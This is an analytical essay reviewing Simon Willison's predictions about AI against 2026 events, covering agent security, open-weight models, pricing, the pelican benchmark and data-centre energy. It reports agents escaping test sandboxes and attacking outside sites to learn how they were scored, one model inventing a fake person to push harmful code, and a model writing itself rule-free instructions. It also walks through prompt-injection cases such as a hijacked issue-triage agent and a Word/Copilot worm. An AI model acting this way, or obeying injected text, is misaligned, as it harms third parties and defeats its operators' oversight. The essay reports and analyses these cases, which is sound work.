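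Parts of this did happen. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, had set up Claude Code to sort the bug reports that anyone could submit to its project. The researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in the title of a report could take over this agent. The agent couldn't access the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared stored files with another automated process that could. Cline was slow to act on Khan's warning, and someone used the flaw to publish an altered version that installed OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant. The harm was small only because the intruder chose not to do anything worse.

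In July the researcher Håkon Måløy demonstrated a worm in Microsoft Word that spread through documents rather than software packages. Hidden instructions in one document could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy them into the next. After 144 days Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

In September Willison said that the exact disaster he had predicted, in which hijacked coding agents would cause real economic damage, "hasn't really played out". In November he listed the subject as "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen" in *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026). He had evidently given up on the prediction, though it had until January 2027 to come true.

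He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing". He wanted to run other people's code on his own devices without it stealing data or deleting files, and thought the technology existed but was too awkward to use. In September he cited as progress that around 40 of 277 sessions at a conference touched on sandboxing or agent security. That shows the problem is getting attention, but not that anyone has solved it. A month earlier, Rehberger was still advising people to set up their own sandbox, restrict its network access and keep their passwords out of it, which they wouldn't need to do if sandboxing were solved.

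### Harm without an attacker

The best-known security incidents of 2026 happened without prompt injection by an outsider. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, without its usual safeguards against hacking, on a set of hacking exercises called CyberGym. The test ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep the model off the internet, according to Against Moloch's *AI Radar #35*. OpenAI's agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

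Willison soon created a blog tag called "accidental-cyberattacks". Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had attacked real organisations during tests, some because a testing company had left an internet connection open by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access deliberately, found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its exercises. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project and invented a second person to vouch for the code. The institute knew of no actual harm.

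In these cases, the agents were working on the tasks they had been given but chose methods that their operators hadn't authorised. The lethal trifecta doesn't describe this, because no stranger's instruction misled the agents and nobody was stealing their users' data. A summary of Willison's September talk traces such escapes to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the training that made coding agents useful. If the reward depends only on passing a check, the training rewards any method that passes. People want agents to persist when they meet an obstacle, unless the obstacle is somebody else's security. Willison saw a milder example of this persistence when he asked Claude Fable 5 to fix a display glitch and it built its own screenshot tool and a small server to do it.

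Teaching a model to ignore strangers' instructions does not stop an agent from causing damage in pursuit of its own task. A strict sandbox helps with both problems, as long as the agent can't escape it. The review mentions that an agent's mistake could wipe a user's files, and its snitch section describes agents acting on their own initiative, but Willison did not foresee that agents would attack people outside the conversation.

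When an agent runs short of space for text, it writes itself a summary and continues from that. In a September case reported by OpenAI, a model in training added instructions to its own summary saying it was free of the rules that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour and called the event extremely rare, but it means that an agent's own notes can be untrusted content.

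Willison remains calm about where this could lead. In November he said that agents lack agency of their own, and that he trusts people to adapt and respond if AI becomes very frightening. This is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's essay, which Willison has repeatedly recommended, because one way people adapt to danger is to stop noticing it.

### Defences in 2026

Some of the new defences follow fixed rules, so a cleverly worded message can't change how they work. In June OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests that ChatGPT can send to other sites. This stops the data theft that might follow an injected instruction, but doesn't stop the instruction from reaching the model. Willison liked it, but pointed out that its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode isn't meant for everyone, because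 it makes ChatGPT less useful.

Fixed rules can also have loopholes. Claude's web tool would open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already opened. In July Ayush Paul used the third permission to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

Other defences depend on AI. Companies train models to resist injection, and Claude Code's "auto mode" has a second model check each action before the agent carries it out. In March Willison was unconvinced, because such a check can give different answers to the same question. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans and published these results:

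- Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused 13.6%.
- An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts based on 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

A public challenge had produced a similar result in June, when people tried 6,000 times to get a secret out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed every time.

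If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That would be 0.4% for the 720 attempts and 0.05% for the 6,000. However, repeated attempts at the same scenarios aren't independent, and a skilled attacker will look for an approach nobody tested. Later in August, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't really prompt injection, since Claude was misled about what it was running and never followed an instruction from the attacker. The damage to the user would be the same either way.

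In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, said prompt injection was still an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a weakness shared by four leading coding agents.

Willison has changed his mind. In April, the notes to a podcast interview in Lenny's Newsletter described prompt injection as unsolved and a Challenger-style disaster as likely. *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that by his next appearance, in November, he thought prompt injection might be solved, which he had previously considered impossible. The summer's tests support him for the newest models in well-defended products, but they don't cover the many older or cheaper models that also read strangers'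 messages. In June, when he already believed that training was making attacks much harder, he still advised against using an agent anywhere a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

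## What does the review say about rival labs, open-weight models and costs?

At the end of 2025, the best models that anyone could download came from China. Willison reproduces a ranking that Artificial Analysis published on 30 December. GLM-4.7 led with 68 points, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking (67), MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 (both 66) and MiniMax-M2.1 (64). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came sixth with 61. Five different Chinese companies made the top five models, whose scores are so close that their exact order matters little. A year earlier, Willison had found China's models neat but not "world-beating".

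People who download a model can adapt it, keep their data private and go on using it whatever its maker or a government decides. The last of these advantages mattered in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Willison could not use it again until 1 July.

None of the Chinese labs released their full training data or training code, though they published detailed papers on how to train and run models efficiently. Willison still calls most of their models "fully open source" because of their permissive licences. This is a loose use of the term for someone so careful about definitions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, which outsiders need to reproduce or properly study them. The problem extends beyond Chinese labs. Mozilla's *The State of Open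 Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million pay for?

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its V3 model on Christmas Day 2024. It soon ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, higher than any other openly licensed model. Its low cost surprised people. Willison reported that training took 2,788,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H800 chips, at an estimated cost of $5,576,000, or $2 an hour. Meta had used 30,840,000 hours, about 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which scored slightly worse. At the same rate, Meta's training would have cost about $62 million.

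The estimate is simply GPU hours multiplied by $2, so it excludes costs such as salaries, data, failed experiments and the research that led to the design. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on reasoning examples generated by another of its models, R1, which had its own training cost. The figure is a fair measure of how efficient one training run was, but it doesn't show what a new company would have to spend to catch up with DeepSeek.

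DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later NVIDIA lost about $593 billion of its market value. Willison says investors panicked because AI might not be an American monopoly. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA makes money from sales to Chinese labs too. His 2024 review suggests a better explanation. If a leading model needs only $6 million of computing, perhaps the world doesn't need all the data centres that technology companies are building, or the chips to fill them. Investors soon changed their minds, and by the end of 2025 NVIDIA's shares were well above their level before R1.

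R1 may have mattered more to investors than to users. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed in 2026 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### How far behind are open-weight models now?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, counting back from the date a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a different scale from the one in Willison's review.

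| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind by the same measure. So Willison's judgement that Chinese labs lead in open-weight models still holds, and their lead over American ones is about three months.

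The table doesn't show open-weight models steadily catching up. Llama 3.1 was about as close to the leaders in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026. In *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, Willison (2026) wrote in July 2026 that Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best proprietary models. That is generous, because Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real gap is longer.

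Three months can be a long time when models improve this fast. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models trail proprietary ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that proprietary models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so on average they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If a proprietary model could handle 12-hour tasks, the best open model would handle tasks of about 7 hours. For shorter jobs the difference may not matter, and the open model is usually cheaper. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the proprietary leader, at 60% of the price.

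### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Willison says OpenAI was the "undisputed leader" in 2024, but everyone else caught up in 2025. He thought Google had the better image model and was threatening OpenAI's lead in audio. Many developers rated Claude Opus 4.5 very slightly ahead of OpenAI's best coding model, and Chinese labs had overtaken OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI still had far more consumers than its rivals, because almost everyone has heard of ChatGPT. But in December 2025 it declared a "Code Red" over Google's Gemini 3 and delayed new projects to work on its main products.

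Willison exaggerates the change in OpenAI's position. In his 2024 review, he named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three best available, and his favourite was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's clear advantage then was in reasoning models, where rivals did catch up during 2025.

Image editing shows how quickly a company could lose its lead. OpenAI had promised in May 2024 that GPT-4o would produce images, but released the feature only in March 2025. Users could upload a photo and describe the changes they wanted, and many asked for the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. ChatGPT gained 100 million sign-ups in a week, in what Willison calls the most successful consumer product launch of all time. By late August Google had a model nicknamed Nano Banana that followed editing instructions better and could draw legible text. Its successor in November could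 make detailed infographics. Alibaba's Qwen team also released an open-weight image editor that runs on a powerful home computer. Anthropic released no such tool, which Willison takes as evidence that it was concentrating on professional work.

Willison thinks Google's greatest advantage is its own TPU chips. Most AI companies buy from NVIDIA, which charges a large margin, while Google can train and run Gemini on hardware that presumably costs it much less. This is plausible, though he has no figures for Google's costs. Anthropic also uses Google's chips. In November 2026 Willison quoted a video in which Anthropic's Tom Brown says the company trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days.

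Meta had the worst year of the three. Its Llama models had been the most popular open-weight models in 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025. Meta had submitted one version to the leaderboard LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and released another. Willison objected more to the models' size. Earlier Llama releases often included a model small enough for a laptop, but the two Llama 4 models had 109 and 400 billion parameters and would not fit on his Mac even when compressed. He couldn't tell whether Meta would release any more open models. It released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, with 30 billion parameters and a more permissive licence than Llama's. Willison welcomed the size, although the pelican it drew was "pretty jumbled together".

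By late 2026 OpenAI had not regained a clear lead. In November, Willison judged that four Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met his standard for a leading model, and thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon might too. He had called Gemini the biggest risk to OpenAI. That may be right for consumer apps, but Anthropic was the stronger challenger in the work he cares about most.

### The pelican test

The prompt for Willison's pelican test, which dates from October 2024, is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as text instructions for drawing each line and shape, so the model has to write code that puts the wheels, pedals and legs in the right places. Pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and pelicans are the wrong shape to ride bicycles, so Willison expected little in the training data to help.

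The link Willison observed between better models and better pelicans is less mysterious than he suggests. New models have improved at almost everything, so performance on nearly any difficult task would appear to track general ability over a year or two. Comparing models released at the same time is a more demanding test. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out on the same morning in April 2026. Qwen, running from a 20.9 GB file on Willison's laptop, drew the better pelican, while Opus got the bicycle frame wrong, but Willison did not think Qwen was the better model. In his May talk he concluded that the pelican test "has firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

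Fame may also have made the pelican test less reliable. In the review, Willison argues that nobody was training models to draw pelicans, since even the best drawings were still bad. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew a very good one with a fish in the bicycle's basket. Google's Jeff Dean then posted an animated version, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. Willison joked that the labs might have been paying attention after all. He hasn't given up the test, but in September he called it "probably the world's stupidest benchmark".

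### Can a laptop run a coding agent?

Willison had been losing interest in running models on his own computer until December 2024, when he ran Llama 3.3 70B, a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. A month later Mistral Small 3 seemed about as good and needed a third of the memory, so he could keep other programs open. Models of this size kept improving through 2025, and he did small amounts of real work with them offline.

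Local models improved, but cloud models improved even more. Coding agents widened the gap because they need a model that can call tools reliably as its context grows. At the end of 2025, Willison had not found a local model he trusted to run a coding agent. He planned to buy a laptop with at least 128 GB of memory and hoped a 2026 model would be good enough to run one.

Others reached that point in the spring. Couch (2026) writes in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* that he had concluded the previous December that local models were not ready, but changed his mind after the release of Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, used Gemma 4 on a 2022 Mac and estimated that it gave her about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the leading models. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, was more cautious.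 A graphics card for local models paid for itself within two or three months at his small software business, but he still couldn't leave Qwen unsupervised because it invented things and got stuck in endless loops.

Willison now runs Qwen 3.8 27B, a 17 GB file, on his laptop. In August he tried it on his new 128 GB MacBook Pro and on a small NVIDIA desktop machine (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). Connected to a coding agent called Pi, the model explained how logins work in Datasette, then wrote and tested a program to convert the transcript of that conversation. Although these tasks are modest, the results overturn his 2025 finding.

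Qwen's weakness is speed. Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second, compared with 74 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen's default setting also makes it reason for far too long. It took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, using 22,276 tokens for reasoning and then 3,223 for the picture. With reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes, but the bicycle was worse. A different way of running the model on the desktop machine made it about 72% faster.

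Willison thinks Qwen 3.8 would have competed with the best proprietary models a year earlier. Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026) rates its code lower, somewhere between Anthropic's small Haiku and mid-sized Sonnet models. Even Willison does not use it for everyday work, so his 2025 heading, that local models got good but cloud models got even better, still fits in 2026.

### Who pays $200 a month?

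ChatGPT's $20 monthly price began as a snap decision based on an online poll. In 2025, much more expensive plans became common among heavy users. Anthropic and OpenAI both sold plans for $200 a month, and Google charged $249. None of the companies said how many people subscribed to these plans.

In a month, $200 buys far more than an ordinary chatbot user could use, but coding agents can use that up because they read and write so much text. The JustHTML port would have cost Willison $29.41 at developers' prices, so seven such jobs in a month would cost more than $200.

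For a few months in 2024, most of the world could use the three best models for free. OpenAI ended that in December by offering o1 Pro only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Willison thought free access to the best models was unlikely to return, because reasoning models get better answers by using more computing power on each question. The expensive plans show that he was right about 2025. Open-weight models offer a partial substitute, but the largest need expensive hardware. GLM-5.1, for example, is a 1.5-terabyte download.

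His expectations about prices have held up less well. In 2024 he attributed a collapse in token prices to competition and greater efficiency. Both continued, and Willison (2026), in *ai-in-china*, described DeepSeek V4 as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". But in May 2026 he reported that Google's new Gemini 3.5 Flash was more expensive. By September he was writing about "a new price war". Customers could pay less for a model as capable as last year's, but the newest model was not always cheaper.

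### Data centres and the Jevons paradox

In 2024 Willison argued that cheap prompts must also use little energy. Sources he trusted had told him that Google did not run Gemini at a loss. If so, the electricity for describing his 68,000 photos must have cost less than the $1.68 that Google would have charged. This is good evidence that short prompts use little energy, but it doesn't show that an agent using millions of tokens does too.

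In the 2025 review, Willison uses the Jevons paradox to explain why efficiency gains had not reduced total energy use. The paradox is that making a resource cheaper to use can lead people to use more of it. If the energy needed for each token falls by 90% and people use 20 times as many tokens, total energy use doubles. Willison's example is people who pay $200 a month to run coding agents.

In 2026 Willison mentioned companies that were surprised by how large their AI bills were. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because better agents would have attracted more use even at the old prices, and a more expensive model can also raise a bill.

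Willison nearly left the environment out of the review because he wasn't sure he had learned anything new, but growing opposition to data centres changed his mind. He cites a *Guardian* headline from December 2025 about more than 200 environmental groups demanding a halt to new ones in the United States, and says that local opposition was rising sharply too. The groups' demand is poor evidence of a shift in public opinion, since many of them would have objected anyway. Local opposition is better evidence, but he gives no examples or polls. He considers complaints about data centres' water use mostly overblown, and worries that they distract from energy consumption, carbon emissions and noise.

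In 2024 Willison had also asked whether the new data centres were necessary. He compared them to the railways of the 1800s, when rival companies built duplicate lines and investors went bankrupt, but the public kept a lot of useful track. DeepSeek's cheap training run had made him suspect that companies were building too much. He doesn't return to the question in 2025, but his account of coding agents partly answers it, because agents gave people a reason to use far more computing than a chatbot needs.
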